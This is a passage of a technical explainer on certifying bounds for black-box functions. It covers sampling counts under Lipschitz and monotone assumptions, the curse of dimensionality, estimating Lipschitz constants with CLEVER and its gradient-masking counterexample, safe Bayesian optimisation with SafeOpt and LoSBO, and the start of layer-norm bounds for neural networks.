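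The algorithm next searches for the largest violation, the greatest amount by which the fitted lower bound exceeds the true pixel value. It evaluates the violation at a few points in each interval of angles, then uses a bound on the violation's slope to calculate an upper limit for the whole interval. It discards any interval whose upper limit is below the largest violation already found, and halves the others. It stops when the largest violation found, ξ, is within a chosen tolerance ε of the highest remaining upper limit.

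The true maximum then lies between ξ and ξ + ε. The printed algorithm returns ξ, but lowering the bound by ξ alone could leave a violation of up to ε, so a sound shift has to be ξ + ε. In one experiment, ε is 0.01.

Because the pixel values follow a known formula, Batten and colleagues can compute the slope limit separately for each interval, instead of adding a worst-case constant for the fitted line to one for the pixel curve over the whole range. The Lipschitz bound also has to cover only the small violation left after fitting, so the final shift can be small even where the pixel value changes steeply.

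They tested the method on 50 images of handwritten digits, with a time limit of 30 minutes per image. The results below, for a convolutional network (a standard design for images), compare bounds made of a single straight line with bounds made of two pieces.

| Transformation | Proven robust, one line | Proven robust, two pieces | Undecided, two pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation by up to 10 degrees | 20% | 48% | 52% |
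| Shearing by up to 20% | 18% | 50% | 50% |
| Scaling by up to 30% | 0% | 10% | 86% |
| Translation by up to 15% | 0% | 32% | 68% |

The second piece at least doubled the share of images with a proof. For most of the images still without one, the verifier also found no transformed image that the network misclassifies. Some of these images may be safe under every transformation in the range, since a proof can fail because of pixel combinations that the enclosing bounds allow but no rotation or translation can produce.

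## How many points does each assumption need?

The number of checks an engineer needs depends on the assumption she makes, the accuracy she wants and, above all, the number of inputs. Seven checks are enough for a car whose stopping distance depends only on its speed. Checking a function of six inputs at seven values of each takes 7⁶ = 117,649 checks, and even that may be too few.

### The grid for a Lipschitz function

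Let f have d inputs, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, and let the distance between two points be their largest difference in any coordinate. Let ε be the largest error the engineer accepts when she estimates f at any point of the domain.

She cuts each axis into m equal parts, which divides the domain into mᵈ small cubes, and evaluates f at the centre of each. Every point lies within 1/(2m) of the centre of its cube, so the value at the centre is wrong by at most L/(2m) anywhere in the cube. To keep the error within ε she needs m = L/(2ε) parts per axis, rounded up, and therefore about

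(L/2ε)ᵈ evaluations.

With L = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is 50 values per axis.

| Inputs d | Evaluations | Time at a million evaluations per second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,500 | 0.0025 seconds |
| 6 | about 16 billion | 4.3 hours |
| 10 | about 10¹⁷ | 3,100 years |

Halving the error multiplies the number of points by 2ᵈ, which is 64 for six inputs and 1,024 for ten. Using a value of L twice as large as necessary multiplies it by the same factor.

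No other choice of points does better in the worst case. Suppose the engineer makes fewer than 50ᵈ checks and each returns 0. At least one of the small cubes then has no check in its interior. A function could be zero everywhere outside that cube and form a pyramid inside it, rising from the faces to the centre with a slope of 10. The faces are 0.01 from the centre, so the pyramid is 0.1 high. This function and its negative both satisfy L = 10 and return 0 at every check, but they differ by 0.2 at the centre. Any estimate there is therefore wrong by at least 0.1 for one of them. Choosing the points adaptively doesn't help, as in the proof for arbitrary functions.

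*Uniform recovery of high-dimensional Cʳ-functions* (2018) calls such a function a fooling function and places it in the largest ball that contains no sample.

Proving that f never exceeds a limit M takes the same number of points. If f is 0.1 below M everywhere, each check proves that f stays within the limit throughout a cube 0.02 wide, and covering the domain takes at least 50ᵈ such cubes.

Krieg and Ullrich (2026) survey the general theory in *Approximation of Functions*. They judge a sampling method by its largest error over all functions that satisfy the assumption, and ask how small any method can make this error with n evaluations. The best estimate lies in the middle of the set of functions that fit the data, which for a Lipschitz function is halfway between the upper and lower curves of the envelope.

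Assuming more smoothness does not remove the exponential growth. *Learning general sparse additive models from point queries in high dimensions* (2018) cites a proof that even very smooth functions of d inputs need a number of samples that grows like 2^(d/2), and concludes that methods for many inputs need additional assumptions. Kunsch (2017), in *High-Dimensional Function Approximation*, considers functions whose values and partial derivatives of every order lie between −1 and 1. For these functions, even an algorithm that chooses its points at random needs more than 2^(⌊d/3⌋ − 1) evaluations to bring its expected largest error down to 1/30. For 60 inputs, that is more than 524,288 evaluations.

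### The count for monotone functions

A monotone function can jump, so results on how many points must be checked usually concern the average error over the domain, not the error at each input.

*The Curse of Dimensionality for Monotone and Convex Functions of Many Variables* (Hinrichs, Novak and Woźniakowski, 2010) studies functions on the d-dimensional unit cube that have values between 0 and 1 and never fall when any input rises. It measures the average absolute error over the cube for the function in the class that makes this error largest. Guessing 1/2 everywhere, without evaluating the function, gives an error of at most 1/2. Reducing the error to any ε below 1/2 takes at least 2ᵈ(1 − 2ε) evaluations, so halving the initial error takes at least 2ᵈ⁻¹.

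The proof uses the diagonal split function, which equals 0 where the inputs add up to less than d/2 and 1 everywhere else. If the engineer checks a point t and gets 0, then by monotonicity f is also 0 at every point that t dominates. These points form a box whose volume is the product of t's coordinates. Since the coordinates add up to less than d/2, the product is largest when they are all close to 1/2, so the box fills at most 2⁻ᵈ of the cube. A check that returns 1 determines f only on the box of points that dominate t, which also fills at most 2⁻ᵈ of the cube.

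After n checks, f is therefore known on at most a fraction n·2⁻ᵈ of the cube. On the rest, f could be 0 everywhere or 1 everywhere, and both versions are monotone and fit all the data. Any estimate the engineer makes has an average error of at least ½(1 − n·2⁻ᵈ) for one of these two functions. To guarantee an average error of at most 1/4, the engineer needs at least 2ᵈ⁻¹ checks.

For ten inputs, this lower bound is only 512, but the number of points known to be enough is much higher. *The Difficulty of Monte Carlo Approximation of Multivariate Monotone Functions* (Kunsch, 2018) analyses a regular grid that halves the initial error with (2d − 1)ᵈ points, or about six trillion for ten inputs. The paper also shows that, for a fixed number of inputs d, the smallest error achievable with n points shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d). Halving a small error therefore takes about 2ᵈ times as many points,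 as it does for Lipschitz functions.

In 1957, Richard Bellman called this kind of exponential growth the "curse of dimensionality". Hinrichs and colleagues prove that it also occurs for convex functions, whose graphs never rise above the straight line between any two of their points. Their lower bound on the number of points needed grows roughly like 1.1ᵈ, where d is the dimension.

### What random algorithms change

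If the engineer only wants the average value of a monotone function, random sampling avoids the curse of dimensionality. Hinrichs and colleagues note that 1/ε² random evaluations give an expected error of at most ε for any number of inputs, so 10,000 are enough for an expected error of 0.01. The sample size needed for statistical guarantees doesn't depend on the number of inputs either.

Reconstructing the whole function is harder. Kunsch uses the same class, but with values between −1 and 1, so the initial error is 1. His algorithm splits the function into components that describe how it varies with one input, with two inputs together, and so on. For a monotone function, the components that involve many inputs contribute little in total. The algorithm estimates only those that involve up to roughly √d inputs, and uses the same random samples for all of them. For a fixed accuracy, the number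 of samples grows exponentially with about √d instead of d.

He also proves that no randomized algorithm can do much better. For d ≥ 100 inputs, achieving an expected error of 1/15 takes more than 108·exp(√d − 10) evaluations. For 400 inputs, this lower bound is about 2.4 million, whereas an algorithm without randomness needs more than 10¹²⁰ evaluations. Randomness loses this advantage when the required error shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, because the number of evaluations is then exponential in d again.

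This result is of limited use for verification. The error is an average over both the inputs and the random draws, so the error at a particular input can still be large, and an unlucky run can have a large error overall. The reconstructed function may not even be monotone.

### Why the corner rule still works

One evaluation at the upper corner of a box gives the exact maximum of a monotone function over that box, however many inputs the function has. This is consistent with the lower bound on the number of points, which applies to finding the function's values throughout the box rather than only its maximum.

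Checks at the lower and upper corners of the cube show that the diagonal split function lies between 0 and 1, and these limits are exact. But they don't show where the function changes from 0 to 1, and finding that boundary takes exponentially many checks. The corner rule is therefore enough to verify one fixed limit, but not to build a surrogate that stays close to the function.

The same problem arises with a fixed limit if the upper corner lies outside the domain. Suppose a structure carries ten loads, each between 0 and 1, whose total never exceeds 5. Testing all ten at their maximum may give a bound that is far too pessimistic. A check at a permitted combination limits the output only for combinations in which no load is larger, and these fill at most 1/1,024 of the cube of all load combinations. The permitted region fills half the cube, so covering it takes at least 512 such checks.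 No other permitted check covers a combination that totals exactly 5, and there are infinitely many of these, so the engineer has to test some combinations slightly above the permitted total.

### What 150,000 points amount to

Gauffriau and colleagues used a grid of 150,000 points for the six-input aircraft code, which gives about 7.3 values per input (the sixth root of 150,000). If the inputs ran from 0 to 1 and the code had a Lipschitz constant of 10, such a grid would guarantee an error of at most about 0.69. Doubling the values per input would halve this limit but require 9.6 million points.

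Gauffriau and colleagues state that their method does not work when a function has many inputs and varies with all of them. Their splitting algorithm, which places small boxes only where the function rises steeply, needs as many points as the grid in the worst case. It saves points only when the function is nearly flat over large parts of the domain.

### Adaptive sampling for Lipschitz functions

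Some Lipschitz functions need the full grid, as the pyramid argument shows, but many need far fewer points. *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates* (Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz, 2021) shows how the number depends on the function. Its algorithms search for the maximum of a black-box function and, after each evaluation, return a certificate, which is a proven limit on how far the best value found could be below the true maximum. The paper mentions a nuclear engineering application where a higher output means a greater hazard, so the certificate limits the worst case.

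For a fixed number of inputs, the number of evaluations needed to certify the maximum to within ε is roughly proportional to

∫ dx / (max f − f(x) + ε)ᵈ,

where the integral runs over the domain. The formula follows the margin rule. Where f lies far below its maximum, one check covers a large ball, and the integrand, which gives the density of checks, is small. Near the maximum, the density rises to 1/ εᵈ.

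A constant function is the hardest case because it is at its maximum everywhere. One evaluation finds the maximum, but certifying it takes a full grid to rule out higher values between the sampled points. Suppose a car always needed 120 m to stop, whatever its speed. With L = 7, each check would prove the 125 m limit only for speeds within 0.71 m/s of the one checked, so certifying the whole range would take 21 checks, compared with two for the actual car.

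Adaptive sampling therefore does not reduce the number of evaluations needed in the worst case. It helps only when the function is near its maximum in a small part of the domain. Bachoc and colleagues prove that even an algorithm designed with full knowledge of f needs about as many evaluations as an adaptive one, because its certificate must hold for every function that satisfies the Lipschitz bound and agrees with f at the checked points. The proof assumes that L is larger than the smallest valid Lipschitz constant of f, which is nearly always true in practice.

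The algorithm that achieves this count starts with the whole domain as one cell. It repeatedly splits the cell with the highest upper bound and evaluates f at the centre of each new cell. Its computing time grows only slightly faster than the number of evaluations, unlike that of the Piyavskii–Shubert algorithm. With many inputs, though, a single split can require many evaluations, since halving a cube along ten axes produces 1,024 new cells. The formula describes how the count scales, but can't be used to predict the count for six inputs, because the constants in the proofs of the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of more than 16,000 for each input.

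### One steep place

A single Lipschitz constant has to cover the steepest part of the domain, so one steep region determines how densely the whole domain must be checked. Suppose there are again six inputs and an error of 0.1, and the engineer can prove that the slope is at most 1 everywhere except in one cube, with sides a fifth of the range, where it may reach 10. Outside the cube, L = 1 and five values per axis are enough, which takes 5⁶ − 1 = 15,624 checks. The cube itself needs ten values per axis, or one million checks. Using a single constant of 10 for the whole domain would take 16 billion checks, about 15,000 times as many as the two parts together.

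The saving depends on the function being flat over most of the domain, and on the engineer knowing where. If the function could be steep anywhere, the worst case still requires the full grid. The number of checks in each part also still grows exponentially with the number of input variables.

Ashlagi, Gottlieb and Kontorovich (2020), in *Functions with average smoothness*, use an average slope instead of the steepest one. For each point on the function's graph, they take the slope of the steepest straight line to any other point on the graph, then average these slopes over the distribution of inputs. They show that this average can largely replace the Lipschitz constant in bounds on how many samples a learning algorithm needs, which makes the bounds much smaller if steep places are rare.

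These bounds limit the average error with high probability, so they do not cover every input. A limit on the average slope would not rule out a narrow bump either. A simple measure of average slope is the total of all rises and falls divided by the range of speeds, which gives 4 for the car's stopping distance. The bump at 27 m/s raises this to 5.6, and a bump of the same height never raises it above 6, however thin it is.

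### Few inputs and separate parts

If f depends on only two of its inputs, it cannot contain an isolated pyramid. Any bump continues unchanged in the directions of the other inputs, which makes it much easier to find. The engineer doesn't have to know which two inputs matter. For every pair, she runs a full grid over those two inputs and holds the others fixed. One of these grids covers the pair that matters, so if every checked value is far enough below the limit, the limit holds on the whole domain. This takes d(d − 1)/2 grids of (L/2ε)² points each.

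*Learning Functions of Few Arbitrary Linear Parameters in High Dimensions* (Fornasier, Schnass and Vybiral, 2010) allows the function to depend on a few unknown weighted sums of the inputs, such as a total load. Under further conditions on the function, the complexity of the paper's algorithms grows only polynomially with the number of inputs. But the sampling points are random, so the result holds with high probability rather than with certainty.

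A function can also depend on all its inputs if it is a sum of parts with one input each. The engineer chooses a base point b and varies one input at a time. Write f(b; xᵢ) for the value of f when input i is xᵢ and all the others are as in b. Then

f(x) = f(b; x₁) + … + f(b; x_d) − (d − 1)·f(b).

All the parts can rise at the same time, so L limits the sum of their steepest slopes. With m evenly spaced values per input, the parts' errors therefore add up to at most L/(2m), the same bound as for the full grid. The number of evaluations falls from mᵈ to dm + 1.

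| Function with L = 10, error 0.1 | 2 inputs | 6 inputs | 10 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further structure | 2,500 | 16 billion | 10¹⁷ |
| Depends on two unknown inputs | 2,500 | 37,500 | 112,500 |
| Sum of one-input parts | 101 | 301 | 501 |

Both structures reduce the number of points needed in the worst case, because they exclude the functions that make the full grid necessary. But the function must fit the assumed structure almost exactly. *Constructive Approximation of High-Dimensional Functions with Small Efficient Dimension* (2024) covers functions that are a sum of parts with few inputs plus a small remainder. If the remainder is at most η in size, a limit proven for a function of two inputs rises by up to 2η, since the remainder can lower the checked value and raise the value elsewhere. A pyramid that depends on all ten inputs would count as remainder, so the engineer needs a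 reason to believe that the function contains no such pyramid.

### Monotonicity with a slope limit

Monotonicity and a Lipschitz bound each exclude functions that the other allows. The Lipschitz bound rules out jumps, and monotonicity rules out hidden bumps on flat stretches. The constant function is the hardest case under a Lipschitz bound alone, but it becomes the easiest when monotonicity is also assumed. A monotone function with the same value at the lower and upper corners of a box is constant throughout the box, so an adaptive algorithm can skip a flat region after two checks.

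The worst case improves less. With one input, adding monotonicity to a Lipschitz bound halves the number of points. With several inputs, a fooling function still exists. One example is the sum of a function that rises with every input at a slope of L/(d + 1) and a pyramid with sides of the same slope. Where the pyramid falls, the two slopes cancel, so the sum remains monotone. Where it rises, the slopes of all d inputs and the pyramid add up to L, so the sum also respects the Lipschitz bound.

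The pyramid is d + 1 times lower than the one in the original proof, so the lower bound is about (L/(2(d + 1)ε))ᵈ evaluations. For L = 10 and an error of 0.1, rounding down to a whole number of cubes per side gives at least 117,649 evaluations for six inputs and 1,048,576 for ten. The true requirement may be much higher. Halving a small error multiplies the lower bound by about 2ᵈ.

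## Can the Lipschitz constant be estimated from samples?

Every Lipschitz count in the previous section assumed that L was known. If the function is a black box, an engineer can try to estimate L by evaluating the function at many inputs and taking the steepest slope between any two of them. This estimate is only a lower bound on L, because pairs she didn't sample may have steeper slopes, and a certificate needs an upper bound.

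The steepest slope between the car's seven checks is 6.5, between 25 and 30 m/s, but the true Lipschitz constant is 7. If she uses 6.5 in the envelope, its upper and lower curves coincide between these two speeds, which implies that she knows the stopping distance there exactly. At 27.5 m/s both curves give 103.75 m, but the true distance is 103.125 m.

The altered function with the bump at 27 m/s returns the same seven values, so the estimate is again 6.5, although the function's true constant is 36.4. The envelope then puts the maximum at 120 m, but the function reaches 129.9 m.

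Keslin (2026), in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound*, states that no upper bound on the Lipschitz constant can be estimated unless every input has been sampled, because the constant is a supremum over the whole domain. The bump argument from the first section proves this, even for random samples. Whatever bound the engineer proposes, the function could have a steeper bump so thin that nearly every sampling run misses it.

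### What noisy data can show

Noise can make the slope between two nearby samples far too large. *Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (2020) corrects for this when each output is known to be wrong by at most a and each input by at most b. It subtracts 2a from the difference in outputs and adds 2b to the distance between inputs before dividing. The largest corrected slope is again a lower bound on L.

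The paper then applies a result from learning theory that amounts to the zero-failure bound. After (1/ε)·ln(1/δ) random draws, with confidence 1 − δ, at most a share ε of new draws has a slope above the estimate. The paper concludes that the estimate is close to the true constant with high probability, but the bound limits only the share of steep pairs, not how steep they are. For example, if the bump keeps its height of 30 m and shrinks to a radius of 0.001 m/s, at most one in 7,500 random pairs of speeds has a slope above 7, yet L is about 30,000.

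Keslin handles normally distributed noise, which can be arbitrarily large. For each candidate constant λ, the method tests whether some function with a Lipschitz constant of at most λ passes close enough to the averaged measurements. The smallest λ that passes is a lower confidence bound, meaning that the true constant is at least this large with probability at least 1 − α. Keslin shows that the bound approaches the true constant as the number of randomly drawn inputs grows, provided that the domain is closed and bounded, the noise variance has upper and lower limits, and each input is measured more than three times.

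Despite the paper's title, the method gives a lower bound. Keslin suggests choosing a large α, so that the bound exceeds the true constant more often and can serve "in some sense" as an upper bound. But the excess comes from the noise, so with nearly exact measurements of the altered car at the seven speeds, the method returns about 6.5 for any α.

### A safety factor or a limit on curvature

The simplest fix is to multiply the estimate by a safety factor. A factor of 1.1 raises the car's estimate from 6.5 to 7.15, which is enough. The altered car would need a factor of 5.6. Using a factor of 1.1 assumes that the steepest slope anywhere is at most 1.1 times the steepest slope in the sample, and we can't confirm that from the sample.

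A known bound on the second derivative gives a true upper limit on L. If the slope changes by at most H per m/s, then between two checks a distance h apart it differs from the sampled slope by at most H·h/2. For the car, H is 0.2 and h is 5, so L is at most 6.5 + 0.5 = 7, which is its exact value. The altered car violates this assumption because its slope jumps at the corners of the bump.

The wave s(v), which also passes all seven checks, has a second derivative of up to about 23.9. With that value of H, the rule gives an upper limit of 66 on the wave's slope. This limit is valid but loose, since the steepest slope is about 25. To use the rule, the engineer has to know H. If she has to estimate it from samples, she has the same problem with the second derivative that she had with the slope.

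### How quickly do the estimates improve?

An estimate that is always too low can still approach L as the sample grows. *On the Theory of Lipschitz Continuous Machine Learning* (Huang, 2023) describes the need to know or learn L as one of the main practical drawbacks of methods based on Lipschitz constants, and notes that few estimation methods are guaranteed to converge.

Huang, Roberts and Calliess (2023), in *On the Sample Complexity of Lipschitz Constant Estimation*, prove lower bounds on the number of samples any method needs to estimate the constant, with and without noise, under mild assumptions on the function. They also propose LCLS, an estimator based on least squares regression that converges to the true constant under general assumptions on the noise. The number of samples it needs grows at the best possible rate when the noise is absent or Gaussian. A finite-sample guarantee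 like this must somehow exclude arbitrarily thin bumps, or the impossibility argument above would apply.

A simple scheme shows why noise so greatly increases the number of measurements needed. With the same limit H on curvature, a slope measured over a distance h is wrong by at most H·h/2. To halve this error, the engineer halves h, which takes 2ᵈ times as many places for d inputs. Halving h also doubles the error from random noise, so to halve that error too, she needs 16 times as many measurements at each place. With a single input, halving the overall error therefore takes 32 times as many measurements.

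*Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) treats the slope between two random inputs as a random variable and estimates its probability density, in order to find a value above L. Its worst-case analysis bounds the probability that no pair among n uniform samples comes close to the true constant by

3·exp(−n·κ·δ^(2d−1)),

where δ sets the permitted shortfall and κ depends on the number of inputs d. Halving δ therefore doubles the required sample for one input and multiplies it by 2,048 for six. The proof needs two samples on suitable sides of the steepest point, both in a small neighbourhood where the slope is nearly as large. The thinner the bump, the smaller that neighbourhood.

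*Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017) estimates L by choosing from a preset list of increasing values, and proves that with uniform random samples the estimate becomes valid after finitely many evaluations. Suppose the list is 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the engineer rounds the steepest sampled slope up to the next value. The car's seven checks give 8, which is valid. The altered car needs 64, which she reaches only after sampling two speeds on or very near the rising side of the bump. Until then she has no sign that 8 is too low, so although the theorem guarantees that she will eventually get a valid estimate, she can't tell from the data when she has one.

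### CLEVER: fitting a distribution to the steepest slopes

A more ambitious fix uses extreme value theory to try to infer the steepest slope from the distribution of the largest sampled slopes. Its best-known use is CLEVER, a robustness score for neural network classifiers that Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*.

The score starts from the margin rule. Let g(x) be the network's output for the class it assigns to the image x₀, minus its output for another class. At x₀, g is positive, and the network switches to the other class only where g falls to zero. If g has a Lipschitz constant of L within a distance R of x₀, the network cannot switch to that class at any image closer to x₀ than the smaller of g(x₀)/L and R.

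To estimate L, Weng and colleagues draw 1,024 random points within the distance R and calculate the size of the gradient of g at each. They keep only the largest value and repeat this 500 times. Extreme value theory allows three limiting shapes for the distribution of such maxima. They choose the reverse Weibull distribution, which has a finite upper end:

G(y) = exp( −((a − y)/b)ᶜ ) for y < a, and 1 above a.

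They fit a, b and c to the 500 maxima and use the fitted upper end a as the estimate of L. The score is the smaller of g(x₀)/a and R. To get a score that covers every other class, they repeat the procedure for each one and take the lowest score.

In a standard statistical test, the sampled maxima were consistent with a reverse Weibull distribution for nearly all images. But the test uses only the sampled gradients, so it cannot detect a small steep region that contains none of the 512,000 sampled points.

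Weng and colleagues compared the scores with the distances to the closest misclassified images that attacks found. Some of the networks were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The results below are for randomly chosen target classes and use the Euclidean distance between images.

| Network | Average distance found by attack | Average CLEVER score | Images with a score above that distance |
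|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 0.603 | 0.439 | 2% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.647 | 0.299 | 2% |
| Inception-v3 | 0.595 | 0.466 | 23% |

The last column covers cases where the attack found a misclassified image within the distance given as safe by the score, so the estimate of L was too low. This happened for 25% of the Inception-v3 images when the attack targeted the least likely class. Weng and colleagues note that the scores exceeded the attack distances by fairly small amounts. The true error rate could be higher than the table shows, because an attack may miss the closest misclassified image.

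They also tested an older method from Wood and Zhang (1996), which fits the same distribution to slopes between pairs of random points. On a network for handwritten digits, the attack found misclassified images at an average distance of 2.0. CLEVER estimated that images were safe from misclassification up to an average distance of 1.2, while the older method's estimate was 9.6, which is far too large. A likely reason is that in a space with hundreds of dimensions, one per pixel, the line between two random points is almost perpendicular to the steepest direction, so the sampled slopes are far too small. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) still suggests the older method for obtaining the Lipschitz constant that its safety method must know in advance.

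### The staircase counterexample

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, constructed a network on which CLEVER fails. He took an ordinary vulnerable network and added a first step that rounds each input value to the nearest multiple of 1/255. This hardly changes the network's answers, but it makes the output piecewise constant, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. CLEVER therefore samples only zero gradients, estimates a Lipschitz constant of zero, and rates the network as highly robust.

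CLEVER is meant only for Lipschitz continuous functions, and a staircase has jumps, so Goodfellow replaced each jump with a steep ramp. This makes the function Lipschitz continuous, and he can make the ramps so narrow that the samples almost certainly miss them all.

The same thing can happen with the car. Suppose its computer rounds the speed to steps of 0.1 m/s before calculating the stopping distance, and each jump between steps is a ramp a thousandth of a step wide. The slope is zero except on the ramps, where it reaches almost 7,000. If the engineer samples the slope at 100 random speeds, she has a 90% chance of finding only zeros. Slopes calculated between widely spaced speeds would still be close to 6.5, so this failure is specific to methods that sample gradients.

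Goodfellow argues that similar failures can occur by accident. Digital computers round numbers, so a computed function that isn't constant always changes in jumps. The gradient of a neuron whose response is nearly flat can round to zero, and CLEVER gives no warning when this happens. Because CLEVER estimates a bound without proving it, a user cannot tell whether a good score reflects a robust network or a failed estimate.

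Weng, Zhang and colleagues replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) that the score is a tool for designers who can see inside the network. A designer who knows about the rounding step can round the image first and then use the original network's gradient at the rounded image. This works because rounding barely changes the image. They tested the correction on 100 ImageNet images with two such steps, coarser colours and JPEG compression. The average score for the class that the network ranked second was 0.142 without either step, 0.102 with coarser colours and 0.115 with compression, so the masked gradients no longer made the network look more robust.

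This answers the staircase example when the designer knows the staircase is there, but it doesn't detect unknown masking or turn the estimate into a bound. The same paper introduces a second version of the score that uses a limit on the network's curvature, for networks smooth enough to have one. Weng and colleagues prove a guarantee that holds when this limit is known, but they then estimate the limit by sampling and extreme value theory, so the resulting score still isn't a guaranteed bound.

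### Sampling where the slope looks steepest

In *Stochastic Sample Approximations of (Local) Moduli of Continuity*, Nazarov, Gehret and colleagues (2025) improve the estimate but don't claim an upper bound. They state that their algorithms always return a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, assuming that the software calculates the derivatives correctly. Their adaptive version divides the domain into regions and scores each one. A region scores higher if the steepest gradient found there is large, if its gradients vary a lot or if it has few samples. The algorithm takes the next sample from the highest-scoring region and occasionally cuts a region in half.

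In one set of tests, adaptive sampling gave better estimates than uniform sampling with the same number of evaluations (60,000). Dividing the domain evenly and sampling each part equally brought almost no benefit.

Checking such estimates requires the true constant. In *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, Jordan and Dimakis (2020) present LipMIP, a program that calculates it from the weights of networks built from ReLUs, a common type of neuron. They also prove that even approximating the constant is hard in general. For one small network with two inputs, the largest gradient that Nazarov and colleagues sampled was within 0.001% of LipMIP's value. Within a minute, LipMIP could handle networks of up to 192 neurons, while adaptive sampling could handle up to 704.

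For larger networks, where the exact Lipschitz constant is unknown, a sampled estimate can be paired with an upper bound proven from the weights. For one digit classifier, the proven bound was more than four times the sampled value. Nazarov and colleagues take this as evidence that the proven bound is loose, but the true constant could be anywhere between the two values.

### Guessed smoothness in safe optimisation

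The consequences of a wrong smoothness bound are easiest to see when an algorithm experiments on a real system. Bayesian optimisation looks for the maximum of a function that can be evaluated only a few times. It uses a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, that gives a predicted value μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x) for every input x. SafeOpt is a version for experiments in which a bad input could damage a robot or harm a patient. It starts from inputs known to be safe and tries a new one only if the model indicates its value will stay above a safety threshold.

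SafeOpt assumes that the true function lies between μ(x) − β·σ(x) and μ(x) + β·σ(x). The theory gives a value of β that makes this hold everywhere with high probability, but that value depends on an upper bound B on the function's RKHS norm, which measures how rough the function is by the standards of the model. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, know of no implementation that uses the theoretical β. Engineers instead set β to a number such as 2, 3 or 4, which voids the safety guarantee.

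Fiedler and colleagues tested the effect on 100 random functions with a norm of 10, with 10,000 runs per function. They measured performance by how far the function's value at the best input found had risen from the safety threshold towards the true maximum.

| Method | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never got started | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
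| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 (too low) | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0% | 0% | 0.018% | 90.90% |

With B = 2.5, at most 1% of runs should have been unsafe according to the theory, but for the worst function more than 13% were. Choosing a very large B isn't a good solution, because the algorithm then often can't find any input that it can prove safe. Fiedler and colleagues also argue that engineers can't judge which values are cautious, since nobody knows how to derive the norm from ordinary engineering knowledge.

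Their alternative, LoSBO, takes safety out of the statistical model. If a measurement y at an input x is wrong by at most E, an input x′ is safe when

y − E − L·‖x′ − x‖ ≥ the safety threshold.

This is the margin rule with an allowance for measurement error. If L and E are valid, every input that LoSBO tries is certain to be safe, however bad the statistical model is. LoSBO uses the model only to choose which safe input to try next, so the engineer can tune β freely. Fiedler and colleagues have no proof that LoSBO always explores well, although it performed best in the table.

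They had generated the test functions themselves, so unlike a user, they could compute the steepest slope on a fine grid and multiply it by 1.1 to get L. They warn against estimating L this way on a real system, because the measurements used for the estimate would themselves have to be safe. Suppose an engineer wants to test a car at higher speeds without it needing more than 125 m to stop. At 20 m/s she measures 60 m, with an error of at most 2 m. With L = 7, she may go up to 9 m/s faster, since 60 + 2 + 7 × 9 = 125. This limit is safe for the original car, but under it she could also test the altered car at 27 m/s, where that car needs 129.9 m.

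Later work disagrees about which constant is easier to obtain. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) repeats that SafeOpt-type algorithms cannot currently be made safe in practice if they depend on a norm bound. *PACSBO* (2024) still uses the norm but estimates it from data. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) argues that estimating a Lipschitz constant is about as hard as estimating the norm. It deliberately overestimates the norm from data and proves that the resulting algorithm is safe.

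The objection is fair if both the Lipschitz constant L and the RKHS norm are estimated from data. Functions with arbitrarily large norms can fit any finite set of measurements, just as functions with arbitrarily steep bumps can, so a safety proof that uses an estimated norm needs a further assumption about the function. But an engineer may know L without sampling, for example from physical limits on how fast a stopping distance can grow with speed. The RKHS norm has no such direct meaning.

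### What to call the result

A bound that uses an estimated constant is conditional. For example, the car always stops within the limit if L is at most 7.15. The bound becomes a guarantee over the whole domain only when the engineer has an independent reason to believe the condition. Calling it "certified" without mentioning the condition hides an assumption that the samples could not establish. It is also inaccurate to call a score such as CLEVER a "lower bound", because it is an estimate of robustness.

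The estimate can still disprove an assumption. If the engineer believes that L is 7 but two exact measurements have a slope of 9 between them, her assumption is wrong. An estimate is also good enough to decide where to sample next or which of several designs to examine first, as long as an error only wastes time.

She can also turn the conditional bound into a statistical guarantee that holds even if her estimate of L is wrong. She builds the envelope with that estimate, then tests it, unchanged, on fresh random inputs. If the function stays below the upper curve at all of 2,995 independent draws, she has 95% confidence that it exceeds the curve on at most one input in 1,000 from the distribution she sampled. With the estimate of 6.5, the altered car exceeds the curve at about 6.6% of speeds, so 100 uniform draws would have a 99.9% chance of revealing the error.

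## Can a neural network's Lipschitz constant be computed or enforced?

An engineer can prove an upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant from its weights, but not from samples alone, however many she takes. It is easy to find a valid bound but hard to find one close to the true constant. If the bound is ten times too large, each check covers a ball with a tenth of the radius that the true constant would allow.

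### Multiplying the layer norms

A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W and adds a constant vector. Each neuron then applies a simple function, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. For two inputs x and x′, the constants cancel, so the results before the ReLU differ by W(x − x′). The length of this difference is at most ‖W‖·‖x − x′‖, where the spectral norm ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so the layer's Lipschitz constant is at most ‖W‖. Passing through K layers multiplies the factors:

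L ≤ ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖W_K‖.

Suppose a small network estimates a car's stopping distance from the speed v and the driver's reaction time t:

f(v, t) = ReLU(8v) + 100 · ReLU(0.3t).

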